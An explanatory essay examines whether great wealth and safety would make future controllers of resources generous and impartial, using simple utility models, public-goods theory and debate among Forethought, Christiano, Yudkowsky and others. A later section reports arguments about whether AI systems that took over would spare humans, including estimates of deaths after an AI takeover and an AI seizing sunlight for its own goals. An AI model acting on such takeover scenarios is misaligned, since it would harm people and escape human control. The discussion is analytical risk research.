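# Would Abundance and Security Make Future Controllers Generous and Impartial?

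## The argument and what it assumes

The cheap altruism argument is a reason some people give for expecting the long-term future to go well. They reason that whoever controls that future will be so rich and safe that they will soon run out of selfish wants and can help everyone else while giving up almost nothing. Even a weak desire to do good would then be enough to produce a good world. The idea comes up mostly in discussions of advanced AI and space settlement, the two developments that could make someone that rich.

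If the argument works, who ends up in charge matters much less than most people suppose. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill encountered a strong form of this optimism while writing *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the research organisation Forethought's series on improving the long-term future. A surprising number of people who read their drafts believed that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and set about producing it.

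### The terms

Controllers are the people, groups or AI systems that decide what happens to most of the resources of the long-term future. They could be one ruler, a few companies or several billion voters.

Abundance means having far more resources than one's material needs require. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) describe a possible future in which machines replace almost all human labour (including research), economic growth speeds up by several orders of magnitude, and self-replicating spacecraft bring the resources of space within reach. They assume these developments and do not try to prove that they will happen. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the decision-makers of such a world to be millions or even billions of times richer than people are today.

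Security means freedom from serious threats to one's survival, position or possessions, and abundance does not guarantee it. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that ageing and local accidents will no longer limit human lifespans once technology advances. They also warn that the same technology could make doomsday devices cheap to build, and that rival developers might create danger by racing each other. A controller who owned a whole galaxy could still fear the owner of a neighbouring one.

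Generosity means spending a substantial share of one's resources for the good of others. Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and wherever or whenever they live. A person can have one without the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose a woman with $2 billion gives half of it to the art museum in the town where she grew up. She is very generous but not impartial, because she gave no weight to the health of children on other continents. A bus driver who sends $200 a year to whichever charity does the most for strangers, anywhere, is close to impartial in his giving, but he gives only a small part of his income. Favouring people who are near, similar or members of one's own group, as the woman does, is called parochialism.

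### The premises and the two conclusions

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Controllers will have vast resources and will face no serious threat.
2. Their self-interested wants saturate: each further unit of resources they spend on themselves adds less, until more adds almost nothing.
3. They have at least some altruistic wants, however weak.
4. Their altruistic wants saturate more slowly than their self-interested ones, or never saturate at all.
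5. Security widens the group they care about, until it takes in everyone.
6. So most of the resources go to the impartial good.

The first four premises describe a shift in spending. A controller with a small budget spends it on food, safety and comfort. As the budget grows, another palace adds hardly anything, while helping another million people is worth about as much as helping the last million was. Past some point, nearly every additional unit of resources does more for the controller's altruistic want than for the selfish one, so a controller with only a weak altruistic preference can end up spending almost the whole budget on helping others.

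Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this. They agree that if anyone deliberately decides how to use the resources of the cosmos, most will go to whichever preferences saturate most slowly, but they object that those preferences need not be altruistic. Somebody might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want an ever-growing number of blissful copies of himself. Others might collect galaxies as people now collect stamps, or want larger works of art than a rival has, which no fixed amount of wealth can guarantee. Premise 2 therefore has to cover every self-regarding want a controller might have, including those nobody yet has the resources to indulge, because a single want that kept growing with resources could take most of them.

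Sincere altruists can also fail to do good. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish wanting to do what is good, whatever that turns out to be, from wanting a particular thing that one believes is good. A controller who fills a thousand galaxies with temples, convinced that this is the best thing anyone could do for the inhabitants, meets premises 3 and 4 but will still have used up the resources if that belief is wrong.

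If the museum donor became a billion times richer, she could fully satisfy the first four premises while spending everything on the descendants of people from her home town. Those premises establish only that controllers would be generous, so the argument depends on premise 5 to show that they would also be impartial. For that, it isn't enough that secure people tend to care about somewhat more people than before. Their concern must extend beyond their nation, their species and creatures with biological brains. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that many groups who won better treatment in the past did so by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. If pressure from excluded groups caused most of the widening of concern so far, security may have contributed less than premise 5 requires.

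The strong conclusion in line 6, then, needs all five premises. The weaker conclusion that everyone would have a good life needs far less, because controllers would only have to spend a tiny share of the resources kindly. Scott Alexander (2026), in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, offers a half-joking version to people in Silicon Valley who fear that a few AI magnates will end up owning everything. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander tells them that the worst case is a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. The arithmetic supports him, since the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars and a tenth of them is more than one for every person alive.

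The weak conclusion needs the abundance in premise 1 and the altruistic wants in premise 3. It doesn't need premise 4, because an altruistic want that a thousandth of the budget would fully satisfy is enough. It doesn't need most of premise 2 either, because the controller can keep craving galaxies as long as he is willing to give up a small fraction of them. Security matters mainly because a controller at war might not spare even that fraction. The weak conclusion also doesn't need full impartiality, only that the controller cares at least a little about everyone.

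The argument does need premise 3, however. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky (2024) responds to people who think superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth takes up about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky as seen from the Sun. The same fraction of luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, but Arnault will not send you $77. He can easily afford it, so whether he gives it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Yudkowsky says he does not mean this as a judgment of Arnault's character.

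The example counts less against the weak conclusion than it seems to, because Arnault is not rich in the sense the argument requires. Sending $77 to each of eight billion people would cost more than $600 billion, over three times his fortune, whereas a future controller could grant everyone's request.

Even if the weak conclusion is true, it leaves most of the future open. "Everyone" might mean every human now alive, with no provision for animals or digital minds. The conclusion also doesn't limit how the other 99.9% of resources are used, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that self-interested people might create beings with poor or even bad lives, such as digital servants, if they profited by it. Whether a small share used kindly is good enough also depends on how value adds up. For someone who thinks a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, a future that uses a thousandth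 of its resources well loses nearly all the value it could have had.

### From Christiano to Moorhouse and MacAskill

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, holds that last view of value. His short essay *Why might the future be good?* (2013), an early source for this debate, contrasts two stories. In one, people want the best for themselves and bargain with each other, which creates a world that is good to live in as a by-product. In the other, some people have altruistic values and use their influence to make the future good on purpose. Somebody who believes the self-interest story will work on efficient markets and competent government, while somebody who believes the altruist story will care more about what future people value and how much influence the altruists have.

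Christiano thought altruists would account for most of the value in the future even if they held only 1% of the resources. Self-interest gives people little reason to create large new populations, or to make sure that new minds can enjoy being alive. It might leave a universe full of automation that experiences nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar view, using Adam Smith's example of the butcher and baker, who feed the town while pursuing their own gain. They grant that self-interest has made humanity much richer, but argue that what is good for existing individuals is too weakly correlated with what is good overall for self-interest to produce anything near the best future.

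Abundance was a minor part of the case in 2013. Christiano relied mainly on patience, arguing that people who care about the distant future save more and plan further ahead, so over centuries they should come to hold most of the influence. He mentioned wealth and safety only once, remarking that human preferences seem to drift "somewhat reliably" towards more universal concern as people meet their basic needs. This remark is an early form of premise 5. It was based on impressions that, by his own account, came mostly from academics and intellectuals.

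Patience gives the argument only weak support, because fanatics can be patient too. *Should we expect the future to be good?* illustrates this with a simple model of competing groups. Altruists who care about the long term start at 1% of the population and fanatics at 0.2%, but the fanatics spread 20% faster. The altruists grow to just over a fifth of the population and then shrink, while the fanatics keep growing. The essay grants that no fanatical group is likely to keep this advantage for ever, but argues that altruists are no more likely to outgrow every fanatical group for ever. It also observes that fanatical movements have spread fastest amid fear and uncertainty. This gives some support to the idea that safety helps, but it doesn't establish premise 5, because even if fear narrows people's concern, increasing safety may not keep widening it.

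By 2025 abundance had become an argument in its own right, and Moorhouse and MacAskill accepted it only in part. They expect future people to spend a larger share of resources altruistically than people do now. They do not think the argument shows that most resources will be spent that way, partly because today's billionaires give away only a modest share of what they have. Nor do they think it shows that altruists will agree on the right aims. They place more hope in bargains between people with different values. Having many controllers also changes the problem in other ways. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a case in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each person does better by using their galaxy for themselves, but all of them would be better off if everyone contributed to something they all value.

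### What depends on the answer

In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it might be. The arguments that went into *Convergence and Compromise* raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10%. These are considered guesses that did not come from a model, but they show that he doubts the strong conclusion. If most resources went to the impartial good, and the controllers understood correctly what that was, the figure should be above 50%, at least for anyone who thinks value grows in proportion to resources.

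Whether he is right matters a good deal for what to prioritize. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and a surviving future reaches 10% of the value of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (an extra 20 points of probability, times 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (an 80% chance of survival, times an extra 90 points of value), which is 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to just 12.5% would gain as much as removing the risk completely. People who accept the strong conclusion can ignore most of this, because they expect a surviving future to become good without further effort and so see survival as the priority.

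### How far the evidence can reach

Nobody alive has the wealth or the safety that premise 1 describes, so all the evidence comes from people in other circumstances. Applying that evidence to future controllers requires a further inference.

Happiness surveys and spending data are evidence about whether self-interested wants saturate. They cover only incomes that exist today, so applying them to future controllers means extrapolating to incomes a million times higher, in a world where money may buy centuries of extra life. Records of how much rich people give, and to which causes, are evidence about how generous and impartial people are when they already have more than they need. But billionaires still have rivals and can lose their fortunes, so applying these records to future controllers means assuming that billionaires would behave much the same without those worries.

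Experiments on wealth and power separate cause from coincidence better, because the researcher decides who gets the money or authority. But the amounts are usually small and the sessions short, so it takes a large extrapolation to get from someone who runs a group task for an hour to someone who permanently controls a civilisation.

Premise 5 has its own evidence, from surveys of values and from natural experiments in which an outside event changes how safe people are. Researchers in this field study existential security, the sense that one can take one's survival for granted. Applying their results here requires assuming that the effects of moving from danger to ordinary safety continue as people become even safer, and that questionnaire answers predict what people do with real resources. The history of economic growth gives longer-term evidence on whether richer societies care about more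 beings, if one can separate the effect of wealth from the effect of the campaigns that excluded groups fought for themselves.

Kings and dictators have come closest to a controller's position, but they are an unrepresentative sample. Seizing and keeping power favours a certain sort of person, and none of them was safe from assassination or old age.

How much this matters depends on who the controllers will be. Studies of today's rich are most relevant if today's owners keep what they have, but the essay *On owning galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to believe that shares in an AI company will one day buy moons and galaxies. If AI systems take control, evidence about human beings applies only as far as those systems have come to want what humans want.

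## The economic model behind the argument

The first four premises describe how someone divides a budget, so a little algebra is enough to check whether the conclusion follows from them. A controller with wealth W spends c on himself and g on others, so that c + g = W. Economists describe his preferences with a utility function, a formula that gives higher numbers to the splits he prefers. Whether he gives most of his wealth away depends on which formula fits him.

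### When personal wants run out

The formula that suits the argument best is

utility = ln(c) + a·g

where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much he cares about others. The logarithm makes his personal wants saturate: raising his own spending from $50,000 to $100,000 adds exactly as much utility as raising it from $50 million to $100 million. His altruistic want doesn't saturate at all, because each dollar he gives adds a, however many he gave before it. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a more general version in their Forethought essay, where the personal term can be any curve that keeps flattening.

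The best split depends on what the next dollar adds in each use. A dollar he spends on himself adds 1/c, which shrinks as c grows, while a dollar he gives away adds a. He therefore spends on himself until 1/c falls to a, which happens when c reaches 1/a, and gives away the rest.

Suppose 1/a is $10 million. Someone with $5 million gives nothing. Someone with $100 million keeps $10 million and gives away 90%, and someone with $100 billion gives away 99.99%. All three have the same preferences and differ only in wealth.

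Those preferences are still fairly selfish. A person with this value of a who spends $50,000 on himself cares 200 times as much about his own next dollar as about a dollar for others. If he cared about others a thousandth as much, his personal spending would stop at $10 billion instead of $10 million. He would then give nothing at any level of wealth most people can imagine, but if he owned a galaxy he would still give away nearly all of it.

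He also gives up very little by his own standards. If he kept all $100 billion instead of stopping at $10 million, he would gain about 9 units of personal utility, because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, but lose about 10,000 units from the altruistic term.

The argument requires only that the value of another dollar of personal spending eventually falls below a, whether or not the curve is logarithmic. If that value levelled off anywhere above a, he would never give. The shape of the curve does affect how rich he must be before he starts giving. The table compares three people who, when spending $50,000 on themselves, all care 200 times as much about their own next dollar as about a dollar for others, but for whom the value of further personal spending falls at different rates.

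| Each time personal spending doubles, the value of the next dollar falls by | Personal spending stops at | Share given from $100 million | Share given from $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | $2 billion | 0% | 98% |
| 50% (the logarithm) | $10 million | 90% | 99.99% |
| 75% | $707,000 | 99.3% | 99.9993% |

Today's fortunes are small enough for these differences to matter. They would barely matter if fortunes were a million times larger, as long as the personal curve keeps flattening. A later section checks whether it does, using surveys and spending data.

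### Giving a fixed share

A small change to the formula removes the result. Suppose the altruistic want also follows a logarithm:

utility = ln(c) + b·ln(g)

The next dollar is now worth 1/c to him if he spends it on himself and b/g if he gives it away. These are equal when g = b·c, so he gives away the share b/(1+b) of his wealth, however rich he is. If b is 0.02, he gives just under 2% of $50,000 and just under 2% of $100 billion.

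The price of helping also doesn't affect the share that a person of this kind gives. If each dollar did a thousand times as much good, the altruistic term would become b·ln(1,000g), which is the old term plus a constant, so the best split would stay the same. Forethought's paper on moral public goods considers this a fair description of current behavior, since people who learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than they had assumed rarely move much of their budget.

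The same paper explains how someone could come to have such preferences. It models a person as two negotiators dividing a budget, one who cares only about personal goods and one who cares only about goods that everyone values. Under a standard theory of bargaining, they choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains. If the first receives c and gains c^α, and the second receives g and gains g^β, the product is c^α·g^β, and they divide the budget in the ratio α to β, whatever its size.

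The split changes if the altruistic negotiator values money linearly and the selfish one logarithmically. They then maximise g·ln(c), where g is altruistic spending and c is personal spending, measured in multiples of a bare subsistence income. The altruistic share is ln(c)/(1 + ln(c)), which is 82% when personal spending is 100 times subsistence and 93% when it is a million times subsistence. The shares are high because the two bargain as equals. Greater wealth still raises the altruistic share, but slowly, because the selfish negotiator keeps demanding a little more.

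A fixed-share giver's preferences are also slightly odd, because g in the formula is only the amount he personally gives and leaves out what other people spend on the same cause. If someone else cured malaria tomorrow, he would still want to give his 2%. Forethought points out that a good of this sort is closer to a private one. He may be satisfying a wish to be a giver, and there is no reason to expect that wish to grow until it takes a galaxy's resources to satisfy.

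### When one want fades more slowly than the other

For many people both kinds of want probably fade, but at different speeds. Suppose that, with amounts in millions of dollars,

utility = −1/c + 0.01·ln(g)

The value of the next dollar of personal spending (c) falls with the square of c, while the value of the next dollar of giving (g) falls only in proportion to g. With both measured in millions of dollars, the best split is g = 0.01·c². Someone who spends $1 million on himself gives $10,000, about 1% of the total. Someone who spends $100 million on himself gives the same amount, or half the total. When personal spending reaches $10 billion, giving reaches $1 trillion, or 99% of the total. Personal spending keeps rising as the controller gets richer, but it becomes a smaller share of the total.

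If the altruistic want fades faster, growing wealth has the opposite effect. A ruler whose only altruistic wish is to end poverty among people now alive might spend most of a modest treasury on it. Once none of them is poor, the wish is satisfied, and he spends any further wealth on other things.

Premise 4 therefore depends on altruistic wants being open-ended, and Forethought gives two theoretical reasons to expect that they are. The first comes from population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes with different numbers of people. If the value of helping people here doesn't depend on how many people live in distant galaxies or lived in the distant past, then under some standard technical assumptions, value must grow in proportion to the number of people at a given level of wellbeing. The second reason applies even to someone who believes that goodness has diminishing returns. If the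 universe already contains far more good than he can affect, those returns will barely diminish over the small range that he can affect.

Both reasons apply to people who value good outcomes wherever they occur, which gives altruists some advantage over egoists. But a third reason in the same paper applies to anyone with linear wants, selfish or not. People whose wants saturate have little to gain from risky bets on enormous fortunes. They would tend to trade claims on distant galaxies, which somebody else might already occupy, for safer resources near home. People with linear wants would take the other side of those trades and could end up owning most resources.

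### Personal wants that never run out

Suppose a controller has a personal want that does not saturate. Call the spending on it h:

utility = ln(c) + s·h + a·g

If s is even slightly larger than a, he spends 1/s on ordinary comforts and every remaining dollar on h, and gives nothing to others, no matter how rich he becomes. In the earlier case, 1/a is $10 million. If 1/s is $9 million, a man with $100 billion spends $9 million on comfort, $99.991 billion on the personal want and nothing on anyone else. If 1/s is $11 million instead, he spends $10 million on comfort and gives the rest away.

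Forethought considers an extreme case in which a sole ruler owns $100 trillion. He values simulations of himself five billion times as much as the things everyone values, so he spends $400 on basic needs and the rest on simulations. These numbers are only illustrative, but everyone else would be left with just as little if he valued the simulations only 1.01 times as much.

Others do better if the controller's altruistic want is strong at first but weakens as he gives more. If m·ln(g) replaces a·g, he gives a fixed sum, m/s, as soon as he can afford to. If that sum is $1 billion, recipients still get all of it as his wealth grows, but its share of his fortune falls towards zero, from 1% of $100 billion to 0.0001% of a million billion dollars.

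Some of the unlimited wants that Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest seem more likely than others. Endless copies of oneself appeal mainly to someone who regards a perfect copy as himself, and many people reject that view of personal identity. A want for more years of bliss doesn't depend on that view and may be the most plausible, because anyone who hopes to live forever could obviously use another star's worth of energy. A controller might also build ever more shrines to himself while knowing they benefit nobody. Some of these wants could even be convex, meaning that each further unit adds more value than the last, as the final stamps do for someone who wants a complete set.

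Competition for rank alone threatens the argument less than a wish for endless copies does, because being first is worth only so much to a person. If two rivals each want the larger collection of galactic art, each one's spending cancels the other's, so both can spend a great deal without either coming closer to satisfying that want. But if one of them also has a linear altruistic want, first place eventually costs more than he thinks it is worth, and he stops bidding. If his altruistic want is logarithmic, the rivalry can keep taking the same share of his wealth however rich the two become.

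Hardly anyone has had the chance to act on an unlimited want, so it is hard to tell how common such wants are. Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses an easygoing friend who seems to have no ambitions beyond his own neighbourhood. Nobody has offered this friend the universe, so his modest life is poor evidence of what he would do with it. Yudkowsky suspects that the problem is worse for AI systems. If training leaves a machine with a hundred miscellaneous goals, he thinks it can likely always advance at least one of them a little further by using more energy. On the model above, one such goal is enough to make the machine's wants unlimited.

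### Causes that never run out

An unselfish, open-ended want can still do little for most people. Forethought mentions people who might want to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, which it counts as having no value, or to punish wrongdoers excessively, which it counts as harmful. It also describes a nationalist who cares 100 times as much about resources spent on his own nation as about the same resources spent on things everyone values. Even if he had no unlimited selfish wants, he would spend nothing on the rest of humanity as sole ruler. He looks just like an altruist in the formula because a·g measures only how much he values the spending, not who benefits from it.

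Better advice might not change such a person's mind. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect future decision-makers to have superintelligent advisers, but note that politicians today choose advisers who already share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. A controller could instruct an AI to reason only within his religion, or only about the interests of biological humans. More leisure might not help much either. In the comments on MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader suggested that richer and happier people have more time to think about ethics. Moorhouse partly agreed, but replied that thinking about ethics still competes with everything else people do in their free time, and that even the ultra-rich respond to social competition.

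The algebra confirms Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion that the slowest-saturating wants will come to dominate the budget, whether or not they are altruistic. Premises 1 to 3 could all be true of a controller whose slowest-saturating want was a collection of shrines. In the model, what rich controllers spend most on depends on which of their wants has no natural limit, and wealth alone does not determine which want that is.

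### The weak conclusion in numbers

The weaker conclusion, that everyone gets a good life, still holds under most of these changes to the formula. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year. In an economy a million times larger, paying a million dollars a year to each of 8 billion people would cost about 0.007% of output. A fixed-share giver could cover that with a b of only 0.0001, the value at which someone with $50,000 gives away $5.

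After giving everyone now living a good life, a controller who wants only to help them would still have 99.99% of output left. To use much more of it altruistically, he would have to want something beyond good lives for existing people, such as creating new people or improving the lives of other kinds of beings.

In *Open Thread 415* (2026), Scott Alexander restates his joke about moons as a plain argument that even less generosity would be enough. If the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1% of wealth would keep people as well off as they are today. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001% would do. He compares these figures with the United States now, which redistributes about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government. He expects the smaller targets to be met because many people getting rich from AI have expressed interest in giving. He grants that people who lose their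 jobs early might suffer badly before the growth arrives, and he treats coups and oligarchy as separate, serious dangers.

Alexander is thinking mainly of human owners. But most of the detailed argument about whether a tiny price is low enough to make controllers generous is about AI, and specifically whether AI systems that had seized power would leave humans alive.

### Whether a low price is enough

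Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault and the $77 concerns AI systems that care nothing for humans. In the model, such a system has an altruistic weight of exactly zero, so it would give nothing however large its fortune. Yudkowsky adds that a controller who did care would hardly need abundance to keep humans alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone could live on 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

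Humans also could not count on buying their share of the sunlight. Arnault might value a cookie at more than $77 and still refuse to pay a stranger $77 for one, because he can get the same cookie elsewhere for less. An AI could likewise refuse to trade with humans and use the sunlight to make whatever they were offering.

Paul Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares about the remaining case, a controller who cares a little. Soares argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI would take the energy in sunlight and in living things because it could use both for something else. Christiano replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. His own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks most human societies would pay much more than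 that for odd purposes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. When the AI has so little to gain, even a faint preference for or against human survival should decide what it does. Carl Shulman, another researcher who writes about AI risk, agreed with nearly all of this.

Christiano put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at about 50%, largely because AI systems might kill people while fighting each other, or while they were still too weak to feel safe from humans. Both are failures of security, the other half of premise 1, and could occur even if the AI systems were slightly kind.

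Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify the rest of the argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use up well under a billionth of its eventual resources. Keeping them only as digital copies might take a trillionth. He guesses an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, from its own preferences or from trade with others who care, and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give roughly a 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. One reader who accepted the structure of the argument put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, so the estimate depends heavily on judgement.

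Greenblatt's reasons why a small motive might fail apply to human controllers too. The controller might be so impatient that a month's delay seems a serious loss, he might be in an industrial race where any delay would lose him his position, or he might never get round to acting on the motive. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even when these need few resources, because any task takes attention. The algebra leaves this out, since it assumes that a controller acts on every want he has, however slight.

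Arnault is a poor example of someone who gives nothing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay put his charitable giving at about $100 million, or roughly 0.1% of his wealth. That share is about two million times the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Others objected that sparing Earth is a single request, and that letting people keep what they already have is easier to grant than a gift. Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Another commenter said that an earlier draft used Bill Gates, and answered the point that he gives a great deal away by saying that he gives for his own purposes and not to you in particular. That is a fair point about impartiality, but making it means conceding that a very rich person may well spend more than a billionth of his fortune on others.

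The disagreement is partly about how an AI would value additional resources. If its main want is logarithmic in resources, giving up a billionth of them is almost no loss, and giving up a smaller fraction is an even smaller loss. If its main want is linear, the loss depends only on the absolute amount given up. The reachable universe contains billions of galaxies, so a billionth of it is still at least one galaxy, and an AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would value that one as much as any other. It would spare humans only if it cared more about them than about a galaxy's worth of whatever else it wanted. Christiano's examples show people setting aside a small share for minor concerns, as the fixed-share giver does. They are weaker evidence about an AI that compares every possible use of every star.

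Both sides also appeal to the messiness of minds. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, so an AI would probably pick up some slight concern for the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky thinks a messy set of goals probably includes an insatiable one. Both could be right about the same AI. It would then keep humans alive if it reserved some resources for kindness, but not if kindness had to compete with the insatiable goal for each unit of energy.

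Yudkowsky and Soares also question what an AI's kindness would be directed at. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It*, they distinguish two kinds of AI that people easily confuse. The first has the full set of human values at a low weight and would act on them once its other wants were satisfied, while the second has a few values that partly resemble human ones. Only the first fits the model. The second might spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want" and interpret that as granting every wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for everyone's destruction. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Its other goals could also distort its kindness, just as humans who love nature might still edit out the parasites.

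This last objection has much less force against human controllers, who know what a good life for a person involves. Christiano's evidence also applies to them more directly, since it is about humans. For them, the weak conclusion is most vulnerable because Alexander's comparison leaves out the bargaining power of people who depend on taxes. Taxes supply the 25% of income that passes through government, and the people who depend on them can vote, strike and withhold their work. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a common worry that a universal basic income would be fragile once machines had made citizens' labour comparatively worthless. Democracy and the welfare state developed after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because elites then had reason to want skilled and healthy workers. If so, today's tax rates are weak evidence of what controllers would give people they no longer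 needed, and the 2% that people give voluntarily is a better guide.

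## What changes when many controllers share the resources

So far the model has had one controller dividing one budget. If the resources are divided among thousands or billions of people, each can also hope that somebody else will pay for the things they all want.

Milton Friedman described this problem in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), in a passage that Forethought quotes in its paper on moral public goods. The sight of poverty distressed him, so he benefited equally whether he or someone else paid to relieve it. People might all be willing to contribute if they knew that everyone else would, but much less willing without that assurance. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in a small community but would rarely work in a large, impersonal one.

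Poverty relief is a moral public good, meaning an outcome that many people value for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Someone who values it but leaves others to pay for it is free-riding.

*Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (Hochman and Rodgers, 1969) turned the idea into a theory of taxation. In its example, Mutt earns $10,000 a year, Jeff earns $3,000, and Mutt is happier when Jeff has more. Up to some point, each dollar Mutt gives Jeff makes them both better off, so Mutt will probably give it voluntarily. With many Mutts and many Jeffs, each Mutt would rather the others paid, so voluntary giving stops too soon. A tax on all the Mutts could then make everyone better off, including the Mutts.

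Paul Christiano gives a starker case in *Moral public goods* (2020). He imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble earns 10,000 times as much as a peasant. A dollar does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but a noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving a dollar to a peasant is therefore worth a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, so he gives nothing. But a one-dollar tax on every noble would give the peasants $1,000. He values that at ten times the dollar he pays, so he would vote for the tax.

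Real taxes are harder to interpret. Hochman and Rodgers later acknowledged the criticism that transfers may reflect the political power of recipients, who also vote, rather than the concern of people who are better off. Future controllers might not face voters who receive transfers.

### Ten billion people and $100 trillion

Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, who wrote the Forethought paper, apply the same reasoning to the distant future. Ten billion people have $100 trillion between them, and each has the preferences

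utility = √x + 0.025·y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)·g

Here x is what a person spends on basics such as food and shelter, and y is what he spends on goods that only he values, such as simulations of himself. g is everyone's combined spending on a good that all ten billion people value slightly, such as new civilisations full of flourishing people.

The next dollar he spends on basics adds 1/(2√x), where x is the number of dollars he has already spent on them. That is 0.05 after $100 and 0.025 after $400. The next dollar spent on personal goods always adds 0.025, and the next dollar spent on the shared good adds five trillionths.

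A sole ruler therefore spends $400 on basics, the point at which more basics add no more than personal goods do, and spends the rest of the $100 trillion on personal goods. If the ten billion people own $10,000 each and act separately, each makes the same comparison and spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on personal goods.

Now suppose they can agree that each will pay only if all do. One more dollar from each person then puts $10 billion into the shared good, which adds 10 billion times five trillionths, or 0.05. That is twice what a dollar of personal goods adds, so nobody buys personal goods. It is also more than a dollar of basics adds beyond the first $100, so each person spends $100 on basics and puts the other $9,900 into the shared good.

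| Who decides | Basics | Personal goods | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | $100 trillion, less $400 | $0 |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Everyone prefers the last row to the one above it, because each person's utility is 505 when they all act together and 260 when they act separately. But someone who kept his own $10,000 while the others paid would get 755, so each of them has a reason to break the agreement.

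This matters for the cheap altruism argument because it offers a way around the argument's most damaging case, in which a single controller has an unlimited personal want slightly stronger than his altruistic one. In this example the personal want is five billion times as strong as the altruistic one, and the shared good still receives 99% of the money. However, the number of people has to exceed that ratio, and four billion people would buy none of the shared good. Davidson and his co-authors tentatively find ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and a few billion somewhat plausible. If the ratio is a few thousand, sharing power among several thousand people might be enough.

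### Getting everyone to pay

Taxation is the usual way to stop people free-riding. Forethought would like a voluntary method as well, since taxes also fall on people who don't value what they pay for, but it couldn't find one that works reliably.

They examined assurance contracts, under which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. A contract that requires everyone's signature removes the temptation to free-ride, but one stubborn or confused person can block it. If 90% is enough, each person can hope to be in the 10% who don't sign. In their model, 1,000 people value the shared good 1% as much as their personal goods. Each signatory would pay $1 and get $9 worth of value, yet the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value the shared good 0.001% as much, each signatory would get $900 worth of value for $1, but the chance that enough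 people sign is 0.001%.

Better technology could make this worse. Anyone who expected such a contract would have an incentive to alter his own mind so that he no longer cared about the shared good. Nobody would then ask him to contribute, and his former self would have got what he wanted without contributing.

For these reasons the three authors favour keeping one government, or a few, with the power to tax. Today's countries have no such government above them, so their dealings with each other are a rough guide to the alternative. Since 1970 the United Nations has had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but nobody can enforce it and most of them miss it. Perhaps each is waiting for the others, or perhaps their voters care less about poverty abroad than the target implies. In either case, a million owners of separate galaxies, with no authority over them, would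 probably be in the middle row of the table.

### When sharing power doesn't help

The result also depends on what kind of preferences people have. People who give a fixed share of what they own to the shared good would give the same share even at a ten-billion-fold discount. If everyone gives 2%, the shared good gets $2 trillion of the $100 trillion whether one person owns it all or ten billion people do, and whether or not they coordinate.

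A sole ruler can do better than a crowd when personal wants saturate. The man in the earlier model keeps $10 million and gives away the rest. If he owned the whole $100 trillion, he would give away nearly all of it, while ten billion people with his preferences and $10,000 each would give nothing unless they coordinated. Forethought finds the same pattern for a broad class of preferences, because satisfying one person's wants takes fewer resources than satisfying ten billion people's. Coordination usually more than makes up for the crowd's disadvantage, but not when wants end abruptly at a threshold.

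Suppose each person wants $1 million for himself and has no use for more. He cares so little about the shared good that he wouldn't contribute to it before he has his million, even at the ten-billion-fold discount. A sole ruler like this would keep $1 million and spend the remaining $100 trillion or so on the shared good. Ten billion such people sharing the same money would each have less than $1 million and spend all of it on themselves.

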